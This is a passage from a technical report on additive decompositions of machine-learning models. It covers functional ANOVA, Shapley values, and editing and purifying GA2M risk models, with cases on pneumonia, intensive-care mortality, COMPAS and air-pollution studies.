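and an additive share of 4ρ²/(1 + ρ²)². This is zero for uncorrelated inputs, 64% at ρ = 0.5 and 99% at ρ = 0.9. The result is correct: when x₂ is nearly a copy of x₁, the product is nearly x₁², which is a function of one input. But the program still multiplies, and anyone who ran it on uncorrelated inputs would find no additive part at all.

### The closed forms of 2026

Enouen and Liu wrote in 2025 that Hooker's version had seen little use in nearly two decades, mainly because it was hard to compute. It seemed to require starting from the most complex term, whereas the conditional version can be built up from simple averages. Two results published in 2026 give explicit formulas for Hooker's version.

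In March, Ferrere and colleagues treated categorical inputs. The simplest case has two yes/no inputs, whose interaction must average to zero in every row and column of its table. If p(x) is the probability of a cell, a table with +1/p(x) where the inputs agree and −1/p(x) where they differ meets this condition. Averaging multiplies each entry by its probability, so every row and column has one +1 and one −1, which cancel.

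When the inputs to AND agree 80% of the time, each cell where they agree has probability 0.4 and each cell where they differ has probability 0.1, so the table contains 2.5 and −10, respectively. Scaling it to fit AND gives an interaction of +0.1 where the inputs agree and −0.4 where they differ, with main effects of ±0.25. The additive share is 83%, compared with 67% for independent inputs.

For a larger set of inputs A, one picks a category zᵢ for each input and compares it with that input's last category:

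φ(x) = ∏ (1 if xᵢ = zᵢ, −1 if xᵢ is the last category, otherwise 0) / p_A(x_A)

The product runs over the inputs in A, and p_A(x_A) is the probability of their combined values. Every function of the inputs is a weighted sum of such building blocks, and the weights solve a system of linear equations with one equation per combination of values. This limits the exact method to around 10,000 combinations. A dataset with 1,728 combinations took half a second, and one with 12,960 took 54 seconds.

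Real datasets usually contain a tiny fraction of the possible combinations. For such datasets, Ferrere and colleagues go through the building blocks from simple to complex and keep each one only if the blocks already kept cannot reproduce it on the observed data. In practice, they stop before going through all the blocks. The table below shows how well the main effects alone reproduced the trained models.

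| Dataset | Inputs | Distinct cases observed | R² of main effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 22 | 8,124 | about 1 |
| Handwritten digits, in black and white | 784 | 60,000 images | 0.54 |
| Connect-4 positions | 42 | 67,000 | 0.45 |
| Dota 2 matches | 113 | 102,000 | 0.36 |
| Poker hands | 10 | 25,000 | 0.003 |

The poker result makes sense because a hand's value depends on how its cards match, and hardly any card means much by itself. For the digits, R² rose to 0.77 with 2,500 building blocks and to 0.86 with 10,000. These increases need careful interpretation, because using as many blocks as there are distinct cases gives a perfect fit for any function.

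*Generalized Functional ANOVA in Closed-Form* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, May 2026) extends the idea to continuous inputs. The building blocks are products of Legendre polynomials, a standard family of curves that average zero over an interval, again divided by the joint density of the inputs involved. The earlier conditions for uniqueness, a bounded box and a density nowhere close to zero, also apply here, and they exclude even the correlated normal variables above.

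There are infinitely many such blocks, so the method keeps only those of low order and low polynomial degree and fits their weights by least squares. Ferrere and colleagues tried it on six tabular datasets, with neural networks, tree ensembles and readable additive models. Main effects and pairwise interactions together accounted for between 85% and virtually 100% of the variance in the models' predictions. On a superconductor dataset with 81 inputs, main effects alone accounted for 86% to 89%.

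The paper presents this as a proof of concept and offers no theory yet of how accurate the estimates are. They are likely to be unreliable for rare combinations, because the formula divides by a density estimated from data. Where that density is close to zero, a small error in it becomes a large error in the building block.

### Combinations that never occur

Neither result makes the decomposition unique when some input combinations are missing. If x₁ and x₂ are always equal, one can attribute the whole function to either variable, and both decompositions are exact. Ferrere and colleagues regard this as a property of the data, not a flaw in their method, and note that it affects any additive model of sparse categorical data. Their procedure returns a single decomposition, but which one depends on the order in which it tries the building blocks.

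Another of their examples has two yes/no inputs that are never both 1. Main effects alone can then reproduce any function of the inputs. On the three remaining cases, OR and XOR from the previous section both equal x₁ + x₂. XOR's additive share therefore rises from zero when all four cases are equally common to 100% when the fourth is missing.

The same example reveals a gap in the March paper, which states that the building blocks satisfy Hooker's condition on any set of observed cases. The interaction block has the values 1/p, −1/p and −1/p on the three cases, so it averages 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 instead of zero. It would average zero only if the missing case were included. The main-effect blocks are unaffected, but on sparse data the higher-order terms may contain parts of lower-order effects.

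Text is an extreme case of sparse data. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-token sequences, and nearly all of them are gibberish that nobody will write. Words that occur together also predict one another strongly. If "Angeles" always follows "Los" in the sample, no decomposition based on that sample can determine which of the two words a model responds to. A conditional decomposition attributes any effect of "Angeles" to "Los", while a marginal one requires running the model on "Los" followed by random words.

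The May result doesn't apply to words because they are discrete. It would apply to a model's activations only if they filled a box with no nearly empty regions.

Researchers who decompose language models therefore tend to construct the reference distribution themselves, using templates or hiding words at random. This makes the inputs independent by design, so the terms are unique and the variance again divides exactly. But the result then describes the model's behaviour on sentences that may look nothing like its training data. The model's response to "Los" without "Angeles", for example, is part of its behaviour but may not be relevant to ordinary text.

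### How Shapley values divide an interaction

Most people who want to know which inputs drove a prediction use Shapley values, which give each input a single number, rather than a full decomposition. Lloyd Shapley proposed these values in game theory in 1953 as a fair way to share a payoff among players. They reached machine learning mainly through SHAP, a 2017 method.

The players are the inputs, and the payoff v(S) of a set S is the model's output when only the inputs in S are known. An input's Shapley value is the average change in output when that input is added, taken over all orders of adding the inputs. The payoff depends on how the unknown inputs are handled, so Shapley values also have baseline, marginal and conditional versions.

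The link to fANOVA goes through the Möbius coefficients, which game theorists call Harsanyi dividends. The coefficient of a set is the part of its payoff that none of its smaller subsets can account for:

m(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T), summed over all subsets T of S

For two inputs this is v(both) − v(first) − v(second) + v(neither), the familiar recipe for an interaction. Fumagalli and colleagues show that m(S) is exactly the corresponding fANOVA term, evaluated at the input one wants to explain. The Shapley value then has a simple form:

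φᵢ = Σ m(S)/|S|, summed over all sets S that contain i

An interaction is divided equally among its members because it takes effect only when the last member is added, and in a random order each member is equally likely to be last.

Applied to the four phrases from the start of this report, the formula adds half of the interaction to each main effect:

| Phrase | Logit | Shapley value of the adjective | Shapley value of negation, present or absent |
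|---|---|---|---|
| good | +2 | +1.25 | +0.75 |
| bad | −2 | −1.25 | −0.75 |
| not good | −1 | −0.25 | −0.75 |
| not bad | +1 | +0.25 | +0.75 |

In this model, "good" has a positive main effect, "not" has none, and their interaction makes "not good" negative. Someone who sees only the row for "not good" will conclude instead that the phrase consists of a slightly negative word and a more negative one. Bordt and von Luxburg state more generally that one cannot tell main effects from complex interactions using the Shapley values of a single prediction. An input can even have a Shapley value of zero while taking part in several interactions that cancel out.

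Comparing an input's Shapley values across many predictions helps reveal interactions. Negation has a Shapley value of −0.75 in "not good" and +0.75 in "not bad", but in an additive model with independent inputs, its value would be the same in both phrases. In the usual plots of an input's Shapley values against the input itself, interactions appear as vertical scatter.

Fumagalli and colleagues found the same pattern when they gave a real sentiment model the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". The word "but" had a negative main effect and a positive Shapley value. The difference came from its interactions, notably the strongly positive ones with "bad" and with "enjoyable". Someone who saw only the Shapley values would think "but" was a mildly favourable word.

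### Shapley explanations and additive models

Bordt and von Luxburg show that this connection is an exact correspondence. Each rule for handling unknown inputs gives one way of writing the function as a sum of terms, provided that v(S) depends only on the inputs in S and equals the prediction when S contains all inputs. Conversely, each such sum gives one rule. A user who chooses a type of Shapley value therefore implicitly chooses a decomposition.

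A series of explanations runs from ordinary Shapley values, which give one number per input, to the full decomposition. The first step beyond Shapley values adds pairs of inputs. If a model has no interactions above order n, the explanation of order n recovers its terms exactly. Shapley values therefore fully explain a GAM without interactions. For a GAM trained on census data, Shapley values computed with standard software almost exactly matched the model's own curve.

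This guarantee holds for marginal Shapley values under any correlation, but for conditional ones only if the inputs are independent. For x₁ + x₂, the conditional Shapley value of x₁ is

φ₁ = (1 + ρ/2)x₁ − (ρ/2)x₂

which depends on x₂ although nothing in the function connects the two.

High-order interactions are hard to estimate. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this with checkerboard functions, each of which consists of a single interaction of known order. With enough samples they recovered a three-way interaction precisely, but they could only detect a seven-way interaction, not measure it. Too few samples produced false lower-order effects. They also found that a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the answers of the most similar known cases, had very high-order interactions but was often less accurate than a GAM. One can still explain its predictions easily by showing the neighbours.

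Enouen and Liu work with conditional Shapley values and propose checking them by training a GAM on the same data and comparing its accuracy with that of the original model. If the GAM is as accurate, they consider Shapley values generally trustworthy for that dataset. If it is less accurate, the values are probably obscuring important interactions.

| Task and measure | Original model | GAM, main effects only | GAM with interactions |
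|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle rentals, unexplained variance | 6.6% | 17.4% | 6.2% |
| Forest cover, accuracy | 80.4% | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| 200 bird species in photographs, accuracy | 65.0% | 33.2% | 46.8% |

For the bicycles, the additive model mainly misses an interaction between the hour and whether it is a working day. For the photographs, the additive model summed the contributions of separate image patches, and a wide gap remained even with blocks of three by three patches. Enouen and Liu take this as strong evidence that Shapley values oversimplify image models, though they concede that a better-designed GAM might narrow the gap.

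A failed check therefore suggests a problem but doesn't prove one. A passed check doesn't rule out interactions in the conditional decomposition, because Enouen and Liu prove that GAMs can represent functions that have them when inputs are correlated. For example, a GAM fits the sum x₁ + x₂ perfectly, but the sum's conditional Shapley values still mix the two inputs. Equal accuracy also doesn't guarantee equal predictions, so it is safer to train the GAM on the original model's outputs and measure how closely it reproduces them.

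## Pneumonia risk: reading and editing an additive medical model

A GA2M needs no separate decomposition, because it computes its output by adding terms that people can plot and read. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known example, a model of the risk of dying from pneumonia. The model's asthma term, mentioned earlier, links asthma to a lower risk of death.

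### The project of the 1990s

In the mid-1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh set out to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital and which to treat at home. They had the records of 14,199 adults from 78 American hospitals, about 11% of whom died. Each record contained 46 findings from early in the stay, such as age, temperature, blood tests and other diseases. The researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which patients would die and hoped to test one in a clinical trial.

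One method learned if-then rules. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) gives the example that if a patient is under 23 and has enough oxygen in the blood, the risk is low. According to Caruana and colleagues, the method also learned a rule that patients with asthma were less likely to die. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where they did better than the average pneumonia patient.

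The researchers assumed that their neural network, the most accurate model, had picked up the same pattern. They knew how to correct it for asthma, but they could not tell what else needed correcting. For example, pregnant women might also have received especially intensive care, which would lead the network to recommend sending them home. The researchers instead chose logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results to get a logit. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could fix that by changing one weight.

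The loss in accuracy is less clear than the story suggests. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Caruana and colleagues cite an AUC of 0.86 for the network and 0.77 for logistic regression on one dataset, but a gap of about 0.02 on the 14,199 patients.

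*Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) found a similarly wide gap in different patients, counting severe complications and emergency intensive care as well as deaths. Its logistic regression scored 0.774 with 1,601 training cases but 0.829 with only 800, so something probably went wrong in the larger run. Its rule learner scored 0.851, not significantly below the network's 0.863. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) reports that the error rates of eight models for the 14,199 patients were all within one percentage point of each other.

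Small gains could still be valuable. The 2005 study estimated that following the network's advice would reduce the share of patients admitted from 59% to 43%, with no more bad outcomes at home than before. But this estimate assumes that low-risk patients who did well in hospital would have done equally well at home, which is probably untrue of the asthma patients.

### Fitting the curves and the pairs

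Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013) proposed GA2Ms in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions* because ordinary GAMs were significantly less accurate than models that allow interactions. As in the Explainable Boosting Machine described earlier, the algorithm first fits curves for single inputs, then tables for selected pairs. It divides the range of each input into bins, and each small tree adds only a fraction of its output to the curve. Finally, it subtracts each term's average over the training patients and adjusts the constant to match the overall death rate.

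*Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (2025) points out that the bins and trees make every curve a step function. A small jump may therefore mean nothing. Caruana and colleagues repeated the fitting on 100 random resamples of the patients, averaged the curves and used their spread as error bars. Based on tests on held-out training data, they kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, so the model has 56 terms.

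Adding only a fraction of each tree affects how the model divides an effect between correlated inputs. If two inputs are identical, their joint effect is 1, and the steps alternate between them, each adding a tenth of the remaining error, then the first input gets 0.1, the second 0.09, the first another 0.081, and so on, until they reach about 0.53 and 0.47. With full steps, the first input would get the whole effect. Both splits give the same predictions, so the patient data can't determine which one is right.

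| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, 30-day readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees (LogitBoost) | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| GAM | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| GA2M | 0.858 | 0.783 |

For pneumonia, the ten interactions raise the GAM's AUC by only 0.003. Most of the GA2M's advantage over logistic regression seems to come from the shapes of its curves. The logistic regression used ranges that medical experts had defined in advance, such as ages 40 to 54, and the GA2M's AUC fell by about 0.01 when Caruana and colleagues gave it the same ranges. With 451 deaths among the test patients, each AUC has a standard error of about 0.01. The exact order of the models is therefore uncertain, although comparisons on the same patients are more precise than that.

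These figures don't measure the model's additive share, because an AUC depends only on how well the model ranks patients by outcome. An interaction can change a few patients' scores considerably without changing the overall ranking much.

### Reading one patient's score

Each term contributes an amount in logits. A death rate of 10% corresponds to a constant of about −2.2. In the pneumonia model, being under 50 contributes −0.27, being 86 contributes +0.35, and a temperature above 41.5 °C contributes at least +1. A patient of 86 with such a fever, and average in all other respects, therefore has a score of

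−2.2 + 0.35 + 1 = −0.85

which corresponds to a 30% risk of death. Without the fever, the risk would be 14%. For a patient under 50, the same extra logit raises the risk from 8% to 19%.

A reader can also check the arithmetic. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026), a study of ground movement in earthquakes, illustrates the method with contributions of −0.36, +0.13 and +0.25. It gives their sum as −0.02 and the probability as 49.5%. The correct sum is +0.02, which makes the probability 50.5%.

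Some of the pneumonia terms reflect the records more than the disease. The database coded both normal and missing values as zero, and 91% of patients have a recorded heart rate of zero. No patient has a recorded rate between 40 and 120, so no data support the curve in that range. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain each lower the predicted risk, which researchers on the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, like those with asthma, received earlier or more intensive care.

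The table for age and cancer contains an interaction that separate curves could not represent. Risk rises with age among patients without cancer, but among those with cancer, the youngest have the highest risk. Caruana and colleagues attribute this to differences between childhood and adult cancers.

In their second study, Caruana and colleagues predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. They trained a GA2M on 195,901 patients, using 3,956 inputs. The model has 4,456 terms, far too many to study one by one, so they sorted the terms by their contribution to a single patient's score. For one patient with a predicted readmission probability of 93%, the six largest contributions all came from drugs, which together suggested aggressive chemotherapy.

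These six contributions add up to 1.54 logits, which multiplies the odds of readmission by 4.7 (the paper says they triple the odds). But raising the probability from the average of 8.9% to 93% takes about 4.9 logits, so the six terms account for less than a third of the difference. The rest is spread over thousands of other terms. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which is generally favorable to such models, acknowledges that a doctor could find too many terms overwhelming.

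For another high-risk patient, the four largest contributions came from the number of hospital stays ever and in the last 12, 6 and 3 months. A stay in the last 3 months counts towards all four numbers, so how much credit each number gets depends partly on the fitting procedure, as with the two identical inputs.

### What the asthma term measures

The asthma term is an exact part of the model's computation, whereas a surrogate would only approximate it. But the model estimates the risk of death among patients whom doctors admitted and treated in the usual way. A doctor deciding whether to admit someone needs to know the risk if that person stays at home.

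Differences in treatment can reverse which group appears to be at higher risk. Suppose that 20% of patients with asthma and 15% of other patients would die if they stayed at home. Intensive care prevents 70% of the deaths in the asthma group, and ordinary hospital care prevents 30% in the other. The hospital records then show death rates of 6% and 10.5%. A model that fits these records perfectly puts the risk for asthma patients 0.6 logits below that of the others, although at home it would be 0.35 logits above.

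Intensive care is a likely explanation for the real asthma term, but the model can't be used to check this because its inputs don't include treatment after admission. Alternatively, doctors may have admitted asthma patients with milder pneumonia than other patients, which would also make asthma look protective because the database contains only inpatients. In their 1997 study, Cooper and colleagues stated their assumption that patients with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. Under either explanation, this assumption may be wrong for patients with asthma.

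Caruana and colleagues, who advocate GA2Ms, warn against reading the terms as causal effects, but argue that the models make it possible to ask the right questions. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) similarly argues that strange behaviour is immediately apparent in such a model, even when its accuracy on test data is high.

Disagreement between a model and doctors can also reveal problems in the data. *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning* (2019) had clinicians estimate the risk of patient groups defined by a model, then compared their estimates with the actual death rates. It treated large differences as signs of either clinician error or a hidden confounder. The clinicians seemed to overestimate the danger of old age. But an important oxygen measurement was missing for 54% of patients, and filling the gaps with the average could distort the model's predictions for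 patients near that average.

This defence works only if someone finds a term surprising. Asthma stood out because its term had the wrong sign. If the records exaggerated the danger of cancer for a similar reason, the term would look plausible and nobody would question it. One could also check a particular suspicion in a neural network, for example by switching the asthma input on and off for each patient and comparing the outputs. The advantage of the GA2M is that a doctor can look through all 56 terms without knowing in advance what to look for.

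### Deleting a term

Caruana and colleagues suggest either setting the asthma term to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. In the hypothetical example, zero is better than −0.6 but still too low, and no one could estimate the correct value, +0.35, from the hospital records.

Setting the asthma term to zero also leaves the other terms unchanged. Several other inputs carry information about asthma, including wheezing, chronic lung disease and a count of other diseases that includes asthma. If fitting assigned part of asthma's apparent benefit to these inputs, that part remains in the model. Any pairwise table involving asthma can also retain part of the benefit, especially if the table hasn't been purified.

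Removing asthma from the data and retraining the model can make the problem worse. Suppose an outcome is ax₁ + bx₂, where both inputs have variance 1 and their correlation is ρ. Without x₁, the best linear fit gives x₂ a coefficient of b + ρa. If asthma has an effect of −0.6, wheezing has none and their correlation is 0.5, the retrained model gives wheezing a coefficient of −0.3. It then underestimates the risk of everyone who wheezes, and there is no asthma term for a doctor to notice. It is safer to train with asthma included, so that its own term absorbs as much of the effect as possible, and then delete that term.

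Caruana and colleagues write that removing a term does not bias the predictions, because each term averages to zero. This is exactly true of the average logit but only approximately true of the average probability. When most risks are low, removing a term usually lowers the average predicted risk slightly.

In *Interpretability, Then What?*, Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022) used GAM Changer, a tool for editing a model's curves on screen. Working with a physician, they set the pneumonia model's asthma term to zero. They also removed a sudden drop in risk above the age of 100, because the physicians feared it would deprive very old patients of care. This affected 28 of the 5,000 patients in the sample and caused two more misclassifications, which lowered accuracy by 0.0004.

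Such figures can't show whether an edit is right. The sample comes from the same hospitals and reflects the same treatment as the rest of the data, so correcting the asthma term may well make the model look less accurate. And a harmful edit that affects few patients will barely change overall accuracy.

Edits depend on values as well as medical knowledge. Wang and colleagues describe a physician who edited a sepsis risk model trained on data from 26,564 children. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. The physician raised the predicted risk for extremely low blood pressure readings because missing a case of sepsis is worse than a false alarm, even though many of these readings were probably measurement errors. For prostate cancer screening, where false alarms do more harm, Wang and colleagues might lower the predicted risk instead.

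Seven data scientists also tried the tool on a loan model that gave lower scores to applicants with almost no debt. Five of them thought the pattern made sense. Two of the five removed it anyway, and one deliberately kept it. One participant worried that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want".

### Evidence from later use

Caruana (2017) argued in a talk that an expert must be able to understand and edit a medical model before anyone uses it on patients. There is little evidence that this improves care. Wang and colleagues reported that a large hospital would adapt the edited sepsis model, but gave no results from its use there. *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission* presents another hospital model of this type and mentions removing inappropriate terms as an advantage.

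*The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* studies how medical care influences the curves. It uses GAMs partly because their tree-based curves can show sudden jumps in risk, which may reveal the thresholds at which doctors start or stop treatment.

Researchers also use these models outside medicine. *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* (2025) uses one to find the tops of severe storms in satellite images. Editing the model's terms changes which combinations of inputs count as a detection. According to the paper, this kind of local correction is impossible even in a linear regression. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) cautions that a GA2M's explanations, though transparent, are not always ones an expert could justify.

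The 1997 pneumonia study proposed the better test of giving the model to randomly selected doctors and comparing their patients with those of other doctors. In the 2005 study, Cooper and colleagues cite a controlled trial with 1,743 pneumonia patients in which doctors could see a model's predictions of death. Hospital use fell without harm to the patients. The trial supports giving doctors such predictions, but it did not compare an edited model with an unedited one.

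## Intensive-care mortality: risk curves before and after purification

In an unpurified GA2M, the pairwise tables can hold part of an input's main effect, so a doctor who reads only the single-input curves may misjudge how the model uses that input. Lengerich and colleagues examined how much this matters in MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care laboratory tests and outcomes. The task was to predict whether a patient would die during the current hospital stay.

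They compared a GA2M with boosted decision trees of depth two, in which each leaf depends on at most two inputs. The GA2M's two-stage fitting favours main effects over interactions, whereas the trees' training does not.

Purification needs a weight for every cell of a table, and Lengerich and colleagues tried three sets of weights:

- **Uniform:** every combination of values counts equally, even if no patient has it.
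- **Empirical:** each combination counts as often as it occurs in the training data.
- **Laplace:** the weights are the sum of the other two, so no combination has a weight of zero.

Purifying the GA2M did not visibly change its age curve under any choice of weights. In the boosted trees, the age curve did change, and the choice of weights mattered. Blood urea nitrogen (BUN), a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail, takes part in many interactions, and purification changed its curve considerably even in the GA2M. Near a BUN of 50, a reader could draw different conclusions depending on the weights.

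Suppose a table adds 1 logit for patients who have both a high BUN and low blood pressure, and that 20% of patients have each condition, independently of the other. With empirical weights, the table adds an average of 0.2 for patients with a high BUN and nothing for the others, so purification gives the BUN curve a step of 0.2. With uniform weights, low blood pressure counts as if half the patients had it, so the step is 0.5. Both versions make the same predictions, but only the step of 0.2 describes the average effect in these patients.

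Lengerich and colleagues consider the true distribution of patients the correct one to use, but they also tried the Laplace weights because many cells of a pairwise table contain few or no patients from the training set.

Purification also made some curves more jagged. It did not change the predictions, so the irregularities must already have been in the interaction tables. Lengerich and colleagues suspect that tree-based models estimate interactions with too much noise. In preliminary tests, simplifying the main effects sometimes made the model slightly more accurate.

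### Why fitting main effects first is not enough

Ideally, a model that fits its main effects first would need no purification. If the curves fit the data as well as any curves can, the remaining errors average zero at every value of every input, so a table of the average error in each cell has rows and columns that also average zero.

Real training falls short of this. The algorithm stops early to avoid overfitting, which leaves some of the main effect in the errors, and every table that includes the input can absorb part of that effect. This may be why the curve for BUN, which has many interactions, changed more than the curve for age. The trees also average the errors over blocks of cells, and if the inputs are correlated, the rows within a block may not average zero afterwards.

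The first stage can be perfect only for the distribution of the training data. In the example above, a perfect first stage would give the BUN curve a step of 0.2, and purifying with uniform weights would then move another 0.3 out of the table.

Fitting main effects first and interactions second can also hide interactions. When the normally distributed inputs discussed earlier have a correlation of 0.5, main effects capture 64% of the variance of their product, which leaves less variance for the interactions to explain. *Using Model-Based Trees with Boosting to Fit Low-Order Functional ANOVA Models* (2022) tested this in simulations with the same correlation. Even with 500,000 cases, the Explainable Boosting Machine did not rank two of the true interactions among its top ten pairs. For another function, it missed two of the four interactions, while the paper's own method, which alternates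 between fitting main effects and interactions, found all four.

Recent medical models tend to contain few interactions, which limits how much can leak between main effects and interaction terms. *Dynamic Prediction of Emergency Department Admissions Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence* uses ten pairwise interactions. *Interpretable Prediction of Myocardial Infarction Using Explainable Boosting Machines* finds that including eight interactions does not significantly improve its heart attack model's performance. The simplest remedy in such a case is to leave the interactions out.

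### The COMPAS audit

Leakage matters more when someone examines a model for evidence of discrimination. COMPAS predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, and courts use it to guide bail decisions. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica released COMPAS scores for defendants in Broward County, Florida, with data on who reoffended. Lengerich and colleagues trained additive models to predict actual reoffending and, separately, to imitate the COMPAS scores.

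Many main effects in one of the boosted-tree models had the opposite sign to those in an ordinary GAM. After purification, the main effects of the depth-two trees agreed much better with those of the other models. An auditor who skipped purification could have concluded that a characteristic lowers a defendant's score when it actually raises the score. The strength of the purified effects also varied considerably with the weights, although the paper is inconsistent about whether any signs changed.

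Leakage may not explain all of the reversals. The paper's label for the model with the reversed signs refers to boosted trees with a single split each, which have no interactions that could contain part of a main effect. If the label is right, some of the disagreement must have come from how the models were centred or fitted.

### Equally accurate models, different curves

Purification rewrites a function that has already been fitted, so it can't show whether a different function would have fitted the data just as well. Finding out how well the data determine the function requires fitting it again with other data or another algorithm. Keeping the same model and changing the weights used in purification shows how much a curve depends on the way the function is written.

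GAMs without interactions let us study the second question separately, because purification can only move their curves up or down. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) compared several ways of fitting them on ten datasets. Four of these methods are enough to show the problem. The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) adds trees for each input in turn, while a "best-first" variant always adds the tree that reduces the error most. FLAM penalises differences between neighbouring values, which produces flat curves with a few jumps, and splines produce smooth curves.

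The table below shows results for the COMPAS data and for MIMIC-II, an older version of the intensive-care database. The PF ratio measures how well a patient's lungs transfer oxygen to the blood.

| Algorithm | AUC, COMPAS | Effect of race, COMPAS | AUC, MIMIC-II | Sharp drop in risk at a PF ratio of 332 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBM | 0.743 | Clear | 0.834 | Yes |
| Best-first EBM | 0.745 | Little or none | 0.833 | Not discussed |
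| FLAM | 0.742 | Present | 0.834 | Yes |
| Splines | 0.743 | Strong | 0.828 | No |

On COMPAS, each algorithm's AUC varied by about 0.015 between runs, far more than the AUCs differed between algorithms. We therefore can't use accuracy to choose between the model in which race hardly matters and the one in which it matters a great deal. The effect of a defendant's length of stay also differed between algorithms, from none in FLAM to strong in the splines.

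Chang and colleagues attribute the missing race effect to the best-first strategy. It gives most of the weight to a few strong inputs, and if these are correlated with race, the model can capture the effect of race through them without anyone noticing. The strategy can also make predictions worse for rare groups. On census data about income, the best-first model's loss (a measure of prediction error) was 5% higher than the EBM's overall, but 19% higher for the 271 people in the racial category "Other". In the COMPAS data, it was 6% higher for Asian defendants, but that figure is based on only 31 people.

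The risk curve drops at a PF ratio of 332 because whoever prepared the data had replaced missing values with the average, which was 332. Doctors usually don't measure the ratio in healthier patients, so this put a group of low-risk patients in the middle of the curve. The splines could not represent so sharp a drop and instead underestimated the risk of patients with ratios between 300 and 600.

Chang and colleagues recommend tree-based models overall, but they found that tree-based curves are not always more faithful. In one test, they kept the real patients' measurements and replaced the outcomes with ones generated from a GAM, so the true curves were known. Each algorithm recovered the curves best when the outcomes came from its own kind of model. When the true curve for blood pressure was smooth, the tree-based models still produced a jump at 225 and a drop at 175.

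### Concurvity

Some disagreements arise because the inputs carry overlapping information. Concurvity means that one can reproduce one input's curve from the curves of other inputs. In the exact case, as Siems, Ripken and colleagues define it in *Curve Your Enthusiasm* (2023), there are curves g₁, …, g_p and a constant c, not all zero, such that

c + g₁(x₁) + … + g_p(x_p) = 0

for every case in the data. One can then add any multiple of this sum to a GAM and change its curves without changing a single prediction.

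Concurvity doesn't require correlated inputs. Let x₁ be normally distributed with mean 0, and let x₂ be its absolute value. The two are uncorrelated, but if the outcome equals x₂, then

outcome = t|x₁| + (1 − t)x₂

holds for every number t. With t = 0 only x₂ matters, and with t = 1 only x₁ does. With t = −5 the two curves are large and almost entirely cancel out. Purification can't choose between these versions because none of them contains an interaction.

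Under exact concurvity, the versions are therefore the same function written in different ways, at least on the observed data. Under approximate concurvity, which is more common, they are different functions that fit almost equally well, and noise in the data largely determines which one an algorithm returns.

Siems and colleagues propose a training penalty equal to the average absolute correlation between pairs of fitted curves. In the example with the absolute value, the penalty reduced this correlation from 0.92 to −0.03 with little loss of accuracy. They also simulated an outcome that depended on only one of two inputs. The penalised model usually selected the right input when the two had a correlation of 0.9, but selected either one when they were identical.

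The penalty makes a model easier to read by concentrating shared effects in fewer inputs. This can be a disadvantage in an audit, because an effect of race that other inputs can also represent may disappear from the race curve, as it did in the best-first model.

Concurvity once affected a major policy decision. In 2002, as the US Environmental Protection Agency was finishing a review of the evidence on particulate matter, researchers found that widely used GAM software could overestimate the effects of air pollution and understate the uncertainty (Dominici, McDermott and Hastie, 2004, *Improved Semi-Parametric Time Series Models of Air Pollution and Mortality*). Pollution varies with weather and season, so the models had to separate its effects from theirs, which largely overlapped.

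One cause was an easily corrected default setting that stopped the fitting too early. Another was the formula for the uncertainty. *A New Variance Estimator for Parameters of Semiparametric Generalized Additive Models* (Flanders, Klein and Tolbert, 2005) reports that the software's variance estimates were up to 50% too small in simulations, which would make confidence intervals up to about 30% too narrow.

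When two inputs rise and fall together, it is sometimes better to estimate their combined effect than to separate them. In *Short-term health impacts of air pollution in Canada*, the separate mortality curves for fine particles and nitrogen dioxide are more uncertain than a curve for the two combined, because their concentrations are correlated.

### Sets of good models

Comparing a few algorithms reveals only some of the possible disagreement. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2023) instead approximates the Rashomon set, which contains all GAMs whose loss is below a chosen limit, such as 1% above the minimum. According to *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), noisy tasks such as predicting recidivism often have many such near-optimal models, and listing them all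 is generally infeasible.

The method works on GAMs whose curves are step functions. Let w be the list of all step heights and w* the list with the lowest loss. Near w*, the loss is approximately

L(w) ≈ L(w*) + ½(w − w*)ᵀH(w − w*)

where the matrix H describes how quickly the loss rises in each direction. Setting a limit on the loss therefore gives an ellipsoid around w*, which Zhong and colleagues adjust to fit the true set more closely. The ellipsoid is long in directions where the step heights can change with little effect on the loss. This happens when changes to different curves cancel out, as with concurvity, or when a step affects very few patients.

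Zhong and colleagues used this to investigate a sudden dip in the MIMIC-II curve at a PF ratio of about 330. Of 10,000 models sampled from the ellipsoid, 7,012 had a downward jump there, and some of the others had an upward jump. The step covered only 0.012% of the data, or about three of the 24,508 patients.

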